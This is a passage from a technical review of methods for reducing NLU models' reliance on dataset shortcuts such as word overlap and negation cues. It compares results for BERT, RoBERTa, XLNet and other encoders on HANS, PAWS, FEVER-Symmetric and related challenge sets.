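In one version, the token ruled out a label instead of revealing the right one. The bias model then assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so reweighting gave nearly all examples the same weight. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% without debiasing and 77.3% for product of experts.

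Product of experts did worse when its independence assumption was false, as in another version where a second token at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the first was reliable. The main model learned to recognize the unreliable cases and cancel out the bias model's prediction. It assigned only 22.5% to the label suggested by the first token, whereas an unbiased model would assign it a third. Learned-mixin avoided this by setting $g(x)$ to zero in those cases, and reached 75.8% accuracy, against 71.9% for product of experts.

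The same freedom lets the main model learn the shortcut itself and set $g(x)$ near zero everywhere, in which case learned-mixin does no debiasing. On SQuAD, $g(x)$ averaged just 0.13 with one of the bias models. Clark and colleagues therefore penalized the entropy of the bias model's scaled prediction, which forces that prediction to have some effect, and the average rose to 5.16. The scores for this version are optimistic because they had no separate data for choosing the strength of the penalty and chose it on the challenge sets.

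Reweighting and product of experts also waste training data, since the main model learns little from any example the bias model solves. *Mind the Trade-off* provides evidence that this waste is why accuracy on MNLI falls. Adding the bias model back to a product-of-experts model at test time restored its MNLI accuracy, but its HANS score dropped to its original low level.

Confidence regularization avoids losing accuracy on MNLI but is less effective when a shortcut solves most of the data. The overlap bias model correctly predicted 12% of MNLI examples and 53% of QQP examples with more than 80% confidence. Many of the QQP targets were therefore almost uniform and gave the model little to learn from. Some of the method's benefit comes simply from training on a teacher model's predictions. Doing so without flattening the targets raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, while the full method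 reached 69.1%.

### Finding the examples without naming the shortcut

All of these bias models require someone to know the shortcut in advance. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) instead use a copy of the main model trained on very little data. They expected such a model to learn superficial patterns first, and tested this by adding to some MNLI hypotheses a digit that usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT-base was right on almost every test example where the digit matched the label and wrong on almost every one where it didn't.

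For MNLI, the copy is trained on 2,000 examples for three epochs. The repetition makes its predictions confident enough for the debiasing objectives to separate easy examples from hard ones. Ten copies, trained with different seeds and samples, scored 79% to 85% on examples that a word-overlap classifier gets right and 56% to 59% on those it gets wrong. They showed a similar difference for clues in the hypothesis, so one bias model can cover several shortcuts.

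Debiasing against more shortcuts also gives less weight to more of the training data. Utama and colleagues reduce this effect by annealing, which gradually flattens the bias model's predictions during training by raising its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8. If the power falls to 0, the last steps are ordinary training, and the challenge scores fall back to those of an undebiased model. BERT can therefore relearn a shortcut late in training.

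Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limit the bias model's size instead of its training data. They fine-tune a version of BERT with 4.4 million parameters on all of MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI but labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. In a sample of 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong, 43% were cases where it predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and another 43% were cases where it predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. These are the two best-known MNLI shortcuts, and the model learned both without anyone specifying them.

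### Why a bias model can be too strong

A bias model should learn the shortcut and as little else as possible. If it also learns to do the task properly, the main model gets little training signal for learning the task.

Sanh and colleagues made their bias model larger while keeping BERT-base as the main model. At first, accuracy on HANS rose and accuracy on MNLI fell slightly. With a bias model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, worse than guessing, because the main model had learned to correct the bias model's mistakes and could not classify accurately without it.

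Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, had the same problem when they trained a smaller model separately and froze it. The smaller model made too few mistakes, and the main model's accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance. They therefore train a smaller and a larger model together. The loss on the combined prediction pushes the two models toward learning different patterns, and a small additional loss on the smaller model's own prediction pushes that model toward the simple ones.

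To keep the larger model from learning those patterns, Clark and colleagues fit each model's final layer separately to predict the label as well as it can. If both models contain the same clue, the combined prediction counts it twice and becomes overconfident, which raises the loss. Training should therefore remove the clue from one of them. The method depends on the two models differing in capacity. When they used the same model for both roles, the results were often worse than with no debiasing.

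Utama and colleagues also use the same architecture for both models, but their method works because the bias model sees so few examples. Researchers can therefore keep a bias model weak by restricting its inputs or training data, as well as by limiting its number of parameters. Utama and colleagues aim for the bias model to reach 60% to 70% accuracy on training examples it hasn't seen, a target that doesn't require challenge data.

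### A second round of fine-tuning

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) leave the objective unchanged and train the main model in two stages. To choose the examples for the second stage, they train a weak model for five epochs and record which training examples it gets right after each epoch. They call an example forgettable if the weak model gets it right and later wrong, or never gets it right. They fine-tune BERT on all the data for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more at a lower learning rate.

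With a weak model that averages word vectors and ignores word order, 63,390 of the 392,703 MNLI training examples are forgettable. The usual shortcut patterns disappear among these examples, though not all of them are counterexamples to a known shortcut. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation word in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. Word overlap is normally higher in entailed pairs, but among the forgettable examples it is slightly higher in the other pairs.

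The second round raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on the same number of random examples reached only 63.6% on HANS, so extra training can't explain the gain. A second round on the examples that BERT-base itself forgot reached 68.9%. That set had only 17,748 examples, but it still gave a lower score when the other set was cut to the same size.

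The first round of training is essential because hard examples can correct a model that has already learned the task but are a poor basis for learning it. BERT-base trained only on the 63,390 forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. A model trained only on its own forgettable examples scored even lower, at 49.6% and 37.9%.

### Changing the data instead of the objective

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, remove the shortcuts from the training data, so that any model can then train on it normally. They first list features that shouldn't reveal the label by themselves, including single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. For each feature $x$ and label $l$, they calculate a z-statistic:

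$$z(x,l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples with the feature, $\hat{p}(l \mid x)$ is the share of them that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the feature and label were unrelated, which is one third for three labels. If a word appears in 90 examples and half are contradictions, $z$ is about 3.4. With the same share in 900 examples, $z$ rises to about 10.6, because that share is much less likely to arise by chance in a larger sample.

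The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z-statistics for each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new example that combines one of these features with the label that feature predicts. For example, if "never" has become too strongly associated with contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions containing "never" but still accepts entailed pairs that contain it.

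Filtering alone would shrink the dataset, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new examples, penalizing it for hypotheses that fit the wrong label. They then checked the examples with RoBERTa-large and discarded those whose labels it gave a low probability. The generator had also learned the shortcuts. The filter would have rejected about 85% of its output when it was trained on SNLI, so they trained it further to avoid the features that lead to rejection.

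BERT-base scored 54.4% on HANS after training on the original MNLI. Adding filtered new examples to the original data raised its HANS score to 62.6% and its MNLI accuracy from 83.9% to 84.7%. Filtering the original data as well raised the HANS score further, to 67.7%, but lowered MNLI accuracy to 82.6%.

Removing shortcuts explains only part of these gains. The new datasets are also almost twice as large as MNLI, and RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT-base, helped select the examples. The filter is based on the assumption that word overlap should carry no information about the label. This is too strict, since in ordinary text, sentences that share most of their words are probably more likely to entail each other.

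### Results on BERT-base

In the table, each arrow points from the result with ordinary training to the result with debiased training in the same experiment. The HANS scores for Sanh and colleagues are averages of their results on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

| Experiment | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known shortcut** | | | |
| Clark and colleagues (2019) | Reweighting | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
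| | Product of experts | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | Confidence regularization | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Filtered original and new data | 83.9 → 82.6 | 54.4 → 67.7 |
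| **No named shortcut** | | | |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| | Product of experts with annealing | 84.5 → 81.9 | 61.5 → 66.8 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| | Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Second round on forgettable examples | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 |

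Methods that don't require the shortcut to be specified in advance do about as well on HANS as those designed for word overlap, but they tend to lose more accuracy on MNLI. Product of experts with an overlap bias model scored 66.3% and 67.9% on HANS in the two experiments shown, and 69.2% in *Mind the Trade-off*. These differences are as large as most of those between methods, so the table does not rank the methods reliably.

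The gains are also similar to those from simpler changes. Tu and colleagues gained 9 points on HANS by switching from BERT-base to BERT-large, and Bhargava and colleagues reached 69% with BERT-base using ordinary training and a better training program. Differences in training time can also exaggerate the benefit of debiasing. For example, He and colleagues trained their debiased BERT for eight epochs and their ordinary one for four.

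Average accuracy on HANS doesn't show the trade-off between the two labels. In the experiment by Sanh and colleagues, product of experts raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 27% to 56% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98% to 81%. *Mind the Trade-off* reports the same pattern on PAWS-QQP, where product of experts raised BERT-base's accuracy on non-paraphrases from 10% to 50% but lowered it on paraphrases from 97% to 71%. Overall accuracy rose from about 34% to 56%, still well below the 72% a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

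In question answering, debiasing helped BERT-base less. Sanh and colleagues found that product of experts cut its F1 on SQuAD from 88.7 to 83.1 without improving its score on AddOneSent. Adding some of the ordinary loss raised the AddOneSent score from 58.8 to 61.0, and the SQuAD score was 86.5. They suggest that their bias model had learned something useful about the task, which the main model then avoided.

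### What the methods predict for larger models

Debiasing could help a larger main model less than a smaller one, because the larger model gets more counterexamples right after ordinary training and has fewer errors to correct. But it could also help more, because a larger model learns more from each counterexample and debiasing gives counterexamples more influence. Which effect is stronger may depend on the debiasing method.

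Reweighting and debiased focal loss may have less effect once the main model can fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that large image models satisfied a reweighted objective by memorizing the exceptions. Pre-trained language models seem less prone to such memorization, but the risk should grow with size.

Product of experts and learned-mixin could fail in the same way, since a model can also satisfy these objectives by memorizing the examples the bias model gets wrong. If the larger model instead learns a general rule from those examples, the greater weight on them should help it more than it helps BERT-base.

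**Confidence regularization** should be less vulnerable to memorization, because a model that fits its targets perfectly will still be less confident on examples the shortcut solves. The teacher grows with the main model, so its targets for counterexamples should also improve.

**Bias models that don't require researchers to name the shortcut in advance** may have to change with the main model. A large model trained on 2,000 examples may learn much more than the shortcut, which would make it too strong to serve as the bias model. The 4.4-million-parameter BERT, by contrast, is equally weak whatever the size of the main model.

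A second round of training on forgettable examples should help less if the larger model has already learned them in the first round. BERT-base forgets or never learns far fewer examples than the word-averaging model, and a larger model would probably have even fewer such examples.

Filtered data should help a larger model only to the extent that it would otherwise have used the shortcuts the filter removes. The new examples could also matter less to a model as strong as the RoBERTa-large model used to check them.

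The share of errors removed can help distinguish these possibilities. On BERT-base, the second round of fine-tuning removes about 20% of the errors on HANS. If a larger model only leaves fewer errors to correct, the gain in points will shrink but this share should stay about the same. The share should rise if the larger model learns more from the remaining counterexamples and fall if it memorizes them.

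## Do the gains from debiasing persist in larger models?

Debiasing still helps larger models on most tests, but the size of the gain depends on the method and on what the model already gets right. A second round of fine-tuning on hard examples helps large models at least as much as small ones. Other methods add less on HANS when the model is stronger, because better pre-training has already removed many of the errors that debiasing would correct.

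The clearest evidence comes from two groups of researchers who applied the same method to the base and large versions of a model. Others compared BERT-base with RoBERTa-base, which shows the effect of better pre-training rather than of size.

### A second round of fine-tuning

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried their second round of fine-tuning on both sizes of BERT and XLNet, each time using the forgettable examples from the word-averaging model. In the table, arrows point from the result after ordinary fine-tuning to the result after the second round.

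| Model | Standard test | Challenge set | Gain | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **QQP to PAWS-QQP** | | | | |
| BERT-base | 90.9 → 89.0 | 34.5 → 48.8 | 14.3 | 22% |
| BERT-large | 91.2 → 88.3 | 36.0 → 54.4 | 18.4 | 29% |
| XLNet-base | 90.9 → 88.2 | 37.1 → 55.2 | 18.1 | 29% |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 → 87.8 | 48.4 → 65.2 | 16.8 | 33% |
| **FEVER to FEVER-Symmetric** | | | | |
| BERT-base | 86.1 → 87.2 | 57.7 → 61.0 | 3.3 | 8% |
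| BERT-large | 86.9 → 86.5 | 59.7 → 67.8 | 8.1 | 20% |
| XLNet-base | 86.4 → 87.5 | 63.9 → 67.8 | 3.9 | 11% |
| XLNet-large | 88.2 → 88.7 | 68.8 → 75.3 | 6.5 | 21% |

The second round removed a larger share of errors from the larger models than from the smaller ones in all four comparisons. It should have helped the larger models less if they had already learned the forgettable examples in the first round. The result fits the idea that a larger model learns more from each counterexample. The difference is more convincing on FEVER-Symmetric, where the share roughly doubles. On PAWS-QQP, BERT-base's score after the second round had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across seeds, so a gain of 14 points is hard to distinguish from one of 18.

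The results on HANS are similar. The second round raised XLNet-large's accuracy from 76.1% to 83.1%, and its best run reached 86.8%. The rise to 83.1% removed 29% of the model's errors, compared with 20% for BERT-base, although the two models differ in family as well as size.

The method lowers accuracy on QQP by 1.4 to 2.9 points. BERT-large originally got only 8.8% of QQP wrong, so its drop means a third more errors. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues think noisy labels in QQP explain some of the loss. On FEVER, accuracy rises slightly for three of the four models.

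None of these models does well on PAWS-QQP even after debiasing. XLNet-large's 65.2% is below the roughly 72% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues give only overall accuracy on this test, so part of the gain may come from the models giving that answer more often.

The second round also helps only with some shortcuts. It did not improve BERT-base's accuracy on the stress tests, ANLI or MNLI-hard. Choosing the forgettable examples with a model that saw only the hypothesis raised BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI-hard from 76.5% to 78.0%. A large model would probably also need a suitable weak model for each kind of shortcut.

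### Cleaner training data

The gains shrink as models get larger in experiments by Wu and colleagues, who removed shortcuts from the training data. In the next table, the models tested on SNLI-hard were trained on a filtered version of SNLI plus filtered new examples. For the other tests, the models were trained on all of MNLI plus filtered new examples. The percentages in brackets are shares of error removed.

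| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 54.4 → 62.6 (18%) | 71.2 → 76.2 (17%) | 75.7 → 78.7 (12%) | 76.3 → 79.1 (12%) |
| MNLI-hard, same sources as training | 76.4 → 79.0 (11%) | 81.7 → 83.1 (8%) | 85.4 → 85.7 (2%) | 86.4 → 86.4 (0%) |
| MNLI-hard, other sources | 77.8 → 80.3 (11%) | 81.9 → 83.1 (7%) | 85.4 → 85.9 (4%) | 86.4 → 86.8 (3%) |
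| SNLI-hard | 80.3 → 82.8 (13%) | 82.0 → 83.7 (9%) | 83.6 → 85.1 (9%) | 83.6 → 84.8 (7%) |
| Average of seven adversarial tests | 71.2 → 74.3 (11%) | 77.6 → 79.9 (10%) | 80.9 → 81.9 (5%) | 81.9 → 83.2 (7%) |

On HANS, the gain from debiasing falls from 4.98 points for RoBERTa-base to 2.91 for RoBERTa-large and 2.73 for ALBERT-xxlarge. The drop between the two RoBERTa models is weak evidence by itself, because HANS scores varied so much across the five runs of each model that the drop, about 2 points, is smaller than its standard error. ALBERT-xxlarge had only one run.

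MNLI-hard gives better evidence because its scores vary less. On pairs from the same sources as the training data, the gain falls from 1.40 points for RoBERTa-base to 0.25 for RoBERTa-large, a difference of about three standard errors. The average gain over the seven adversarial tests drops similarly. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that their method generalizes to larger models holds on HANS and SNLI-hard, but on MNLI-hard the two strongest models gain almost nothing.

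This may be due more to how the researchers made the data than to debiasing in general. A RoBERTa-large model checked the new examples, so most of them will already be easy for another RoBERTa-large trained on them. The gain on SNLI-hard, where the researchers also removed biased examples from the original data, barely depends on model size. The benefit of removing biased examples may therefore persist better in larger models than the benefit of adding new ones, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two versions used different datasets.

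### Adding sentence structure to the training data

Better pre-training can remove a method's benefit even when the model is no larger. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, followed each training sentence with a note on who does what to whom. For "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", the note lists "takes" with "someone" and "the drink", then "holds" with "someone" and "it". An existing program produced the notes, which covered at most three verbs per sentence and were not added to the test sentences.

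They applied this to BERT-base, XLNet and RoBERTa. They don't state RoBERTa's size, but its MNLI score matches that of RoBERTa-base, and XLNet's matches that of XLNet-base. The HANS scores in the table are averages of the scores on its three parts.

| Test | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on MNLI** | | | |
| MNLI | 84.2 → 84.4 | 86.6 → 86.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |
| HANS | 57.0 → 60.5 | 63.4 → 64.5 | 72.0 → 70.1 |
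| MNLI-hard | 75.3 → 75.9 | 79.4 → 79.0 | 80.6 → 80.3 |
| Negation stress test | 55.5 → 56.3 | 57.6 → 60.6 | 57.3 → 57.2 |
| Word overlap stress test | 59.5 → 60.2 | 62.7 → 67.5 | 65.5 → 63.7 |
| **Trained on SWAG** | | | |
| SWAG | 81.1 → 79.1 | 80.2 → 77.8 | 83.7 → 82.0 |
| Subject and object swapped | 27.7 → 47.1 | 37.0 → 63.3 | 49.1 → 60.9 |
| Verb replaced by its opposite | 18.3 → 36.3 | 25.4 → 50.5 | 31.7 → 47.7 |
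| Name replaced | 7.9 → 15.9 | 17.1 → 36.7 | 24.1 → 38.6 |

When the models were trained on MNLI, the notes helped BERT a little on every test and XLNet on most of them, but RoBERTa did slightly worse on all five. Even BERT's gain on HANS is uncertain, because most of it comes from the lexical overlap part, where BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across seeds.

The results on SWAG are very different. In this dataset, a model reads a description of a situation and chooses the most plausible of four endings. A classifier that uses only word overlap scores 26%, about the same as guessing, so the lexical overlap heuristic doesn't help on the training data. To test whether models use it anyway, Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong ending with a near-copy of the premise. If the premise is "Someone holds up a key", the new wrong ending is "a key holds up someone".

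All three models often chose the near-copy. BERT did worse than guessing on two of the three tests, though it had scored 81% on ordinary SWAG questions. The tendency must have a source other than an association in the SWAG labels, perhaps pre-training. The notes helped all three models substantially on these tests. With them, BERT made 27% fewer errors on the test with subject and object swapped, XLNet 42% fewer and RoBERTa 23% fewer.

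So the notes were necessary for RoBERTa on SWAG but not on MNLI. This is probably because MNLI contains counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, and RoBERTa learns well from them. SWAG has no wrong endings that serve as counterexamples, and good pre-training alone wasn't enough. The notes may give RoBERTa an unfair advantage on the first SWAG test, because they mark who does what to whom, which is what that test measures. They also lowered the score on ordinary SWAG questions by about two points.

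Most debiasing objectives would not help on SWAG, because they need a bias model that can solve some of the training examples. Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also make it rely more on another. When Moosavi and colleagues used product of experts to reduce BERT's reliance on word overlap, accuracy on HANS rose to 68.7% but accuracy on MNLI-hard fell from 75.3% to 73.2%. With a bias model for clues in the hypothesis, accuracy on MNLI-hard rose to 77.8% but accuracy on HANS rose only to 59.5%. A gain that persists in larger models for one shortcut is therefore weak evidence that gains for other shortcuts will persist.

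### Debiasing objectives on RoBERTa-base

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, use a model's own lower layers to find shortcuts. They put a classifier on the fourth layer. This classifier learns shortcuts about as well as the top layer but does worse on the counterexamples. During training, they add the fourth layer's representation to the top layer's through what they call a residual connection, so training puts less pressure on the top layer to encode what the fourth layer already supplies. They remove the connection at test time. They also tried product of experts with the fourth-layer classifier as the bias model.

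*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. A language model suggests patterns in the training data and writes each one as a short test that a computer can run. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label, then check whether a classifier uses them. Another language model edits a pattern out of a sentence pair without changing the correct answer. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was using the pattern.

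Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT-base used nine and RoBERTa-base only six, so RoBERTa has fewer shortcuts for a debiasing method to remove. The three that only BERT used all predict contradiction. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it strongly predicts a label.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that the best debiasing method on HANS was a version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rarer combinations of pattern and label. On CivilComments, where a model must recognize toxic comments, the best method was to retrain only the final layer on balanced groups. Scores on that dataset are for the worst of 16 groups, defined by label and the identity mentioned in the comment.

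| Method and test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| **Residual connection** | | |
| HANS | 62.3 → 72.6 (27%) | 73.5 → 78.1 (17%) |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 64.4 → 71.9 (21%) | 66.3 → 72.9 (20%) |
| PAWS | 33.5 → 59.8 (40%) | 40.1 → 60.5 (34%) |
| **Product of experts, fourth-layer bias model** | | |
| HANS | 62.3 → 62.6 (1%) | 73.5 → 75.2 (6%) |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 64.4 → 68.0 (10%) | 66.3 → 69.4 (9%) |
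| PAWS | 33.5 → 59.2 (39%) | 40.1 → 58.5 (31%) |
| **Product of experts with extra weights** | | |
| HANS | 52.4 → 65.0 (26%) | 74.5 → 78.6 (16%) |
| **Final layer retrained** | | |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.0 → 71.8 (31%) | 55.7 → 72.1 (37%) |

The two methods that work well on HANS gain less than half as many points with RoBERTa as with BERT, and the share of error they remove falls from 26–27% to 16–17%. On FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS, RoBERTa benefits almost as much as BERT. On CivilComments it benefits more, because its pre-training hadn't helped there, and with ordinary training it did worse than BERT on the worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to mean that better pre-training overcomes a model's reliance on word overlap but doesn't stop it from associating mentions of identity with toxicity.

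Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT-base scored only 52.4% on HANS before debiasing, while Bhargava and colleagues reached 69% with the same model and ordinary training. Better ordinary training might therefore have produced some of BERT's gain without debiasing, in which case the contrast with RoBERTa is exaggerated. The product-of-experts gains on PAWS came with a drop in QQP accuracy from 91.0% to 79.7% for BERT and from 91.5% to 82.7% for RoBERTa, while the residual connection lowered QQP accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Wang and colleagues also list 8,000 test pairs for PAWS instead of 677, so their scores may not be comparable with other researchers' scores.

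### Why there may be less to gain on HANS

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, used product of experts, debiased focal loss and balanced training data on RoBERTa-large. Their experiments help explain why these methods might have little effect on a strong model, although they did not measure whether accuracy on HANS rose.

They distinguish shortcuts that are irrelevant to the answer from shortcuts that are part of the evidence for it. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, whereas the word "not" in a hypothesis is part of the evidence. Joshi and colleagues express the difference as the probability of necessity, the chance that the label would change if the feature did:

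$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the example, $y$ its label, and $Y(X_i \neq x_i)$ the label it would have with a different feature. The researchers estimated this probability by replacing the feature in 20 examples and labeling the results themselves. It was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks that they had artificially linked to the neutral label.

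A model can ignore the exclamation marks without losing anything, but it has to combine negation or overlap with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high word overlap, with all labels equally common, so that overlap was useless as a shortcut. The model still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones. Those pairs need other knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When they repeated the test with the exclamation marks, the model did about equally well on pairs with and without them.

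Debiasing also left information about word overlap in the model. Using RoBERTa-large's internal representation, a simple classifier could tell whether a pair had high overlap with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 88.3% to 91.5% after debiasing, depending on the method. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply when that information was deleted directly, by repeatedly removing whatever a linear classifier could use. A good debiasing method therefore has to teach a model how to use overlap, which is harder than teaching it to ignore overlap.

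The most useful result on model size compares HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise.

| Model, ordinary training | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large gets only 6.4% of the misleading MNLI pairs wrong, compared with 43.8% of those in HANS. Many HANS pairs require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives or the word "probably" in "Probably the artists saw the authors". Most debiasing objectives give more weight to the counterexamples in MNLI. RoBERTa-large has already learned most of what it can from those examples, and giving them more weight won't teach it grammar that they rarely contain. BERT-base still gets 17.5% of the misleading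 MNLI pairs wrong, so it has more to learn from them.

This doesn't explain why the second round of fine-tuning worked so well on XLNet-large, which started from a similar HANS score. The forgettable examples may cover a wider range of sentences than the high-overlap pairs, since they include any example the word-averaging model couldn't learn. Nobody tested that explanation on XLNet-large in these experiments.

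### Adversarial training

Another way to make a model more robust is to train it to give stable answers when its input changes slightly. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, do this during pre-training with a method called ALUM. It doesn't use a bias model or target any shortcut, so it is a useful comparison for debiasing. ALUM makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word, looking for the change that most affects the model's output, and penalizes the model for that effect:

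$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta}\, \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta), f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, $\delta$ is the small change and $\alpha$, set to 10 in pre-training, controls the weight given to stability.

Liu and colleagues used ALUM for the second half of BERT-base's pre-training. Because each adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long, they also pre-trained a BERT-base without it for 60% more steps. For RoBERTa-large, they continued pre-training from the published model. The table gives F1 for the two versions of Adversarial SQuAD and accuracy for HellaSwag, a harder successor to SWAG. For BERT, the share of error removed is measured against the model pre-trained for longer without ALUM.

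| Test | BERT-base | BERT-base, longer | BERT-base, ALUM | Share | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large, ALUM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 10% | 72.3 | 75.5 | 12% |
| AddOneSent | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 12% | 79.3 | 81.4 | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 | 6% | 85.0 | 86.2 | 8% |

On AddSent, ALUM adds 6.4 points to the standard BERT-base but only about half as much to RoBERTa-large. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 F1 points for RoBERTa-large, but they seem to have swapped its F1 and exact-match columns, because the F1 score they list is lower than the exact-match score, which is impossible. The table uses 3.2, which is probably the correct figure.

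ALUM removes nearly the same share of errors from RoBERTa-large as from BERT-base. RoBERTa-large gains fewer points because it has fewer errors left. In the debiasing results on HANS, by contrast, the share of errors removed fell with the larger model. But ALUM also removed about 12% of BERT-base's errors on ordinary SQuAD, again compared with longer pre-training. It seems to improve models in general, and helps no more with distracting sentences than with standard questions.

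The gain on ANLI is harder to judge, but it is probably much smaller than the 7.3 points Liu and colleagues report. They say ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0%, but they list RoBERTa's scores for the three rounds as development scores, while Nie and colleagues report the same numbers for the test sets. Compared with those scores, ALUM's test accuracy was 1.5 points lower in the first round and 3.2 and 4.0 points higher in the second and third.

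### Debias a small model or use a larger one?

On HANS, debiasing a small model and switching to a larger one had almost the same effect. In experiments by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, BERT-base scored 70.5% after the second round of fine-tuning, and BERT-large scored 70.6% without it. The results on the other two challenge sets are less even.

On PAWS-QQP, the debiased base models outperform the large models without debiasing, by 13 points for BERT and 7 for XLNet. On FEVER-Symmetric, the two are within about a point of each other. The large models do slightly better on ordinary QQP, where BERT-large scores 91.2% and the debiased BERT-base 89.0%.

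Combining a larger model with debiasing works best for BERT and XLNet on both challenge sets, and neither seems to reduce the gains from the other. For BERT on FEVER-Symmetric, the larger model alone adds 2.0 points and debiasing alone adds 3.3, but together they add 10.1. For XLNet on PAWS-QQP, the combined gain of 28.1 points is close to the sum of the separate gains. If size and debiasing corrected the same errors, the combined gains would be smaller than the sums.

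A better pre-trained model of the same size is often an alternative to debiasing or a larger model, and on HANS it scores slightly higher than debiasing. In the residual-connection experiments, RoBERTa-base with ordinary training scored 73.5% on HANS and 87.2% on MNLI. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) raised BERT-base to 73.1% on HANS, more than any of the 11 earlier debiasing methods in its comparison, but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.8% to 79.6%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa would have given about the same HANS score without that loss.

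On the paraphrase test PAWS, BERT-base debiased with the residual connection scored 59.8%, while RoBERTa-base scored 40.1% after ordinary training. The same method put BERT-base more than 5 points ahead of the ordinary RoBERTa-base on FEVER-Symmetric. A developer who judged debiasing only by HANS could wrongly conclude that better models had made it unnecessary.

### Which models have recent studies tested?

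Recent work on debiasing encoders, the family of models that includes BERT, has not always moved to larger ones. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested only BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, using MNLI and CivilComments. They chose these models because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one uses, so they could check their automated search against those findings. They also describe a 2025 method by Jaimes that adds examples written by a language model to the training data. Jaimes tested it on ELECTRA-Small, which is smaller than BERT-base.

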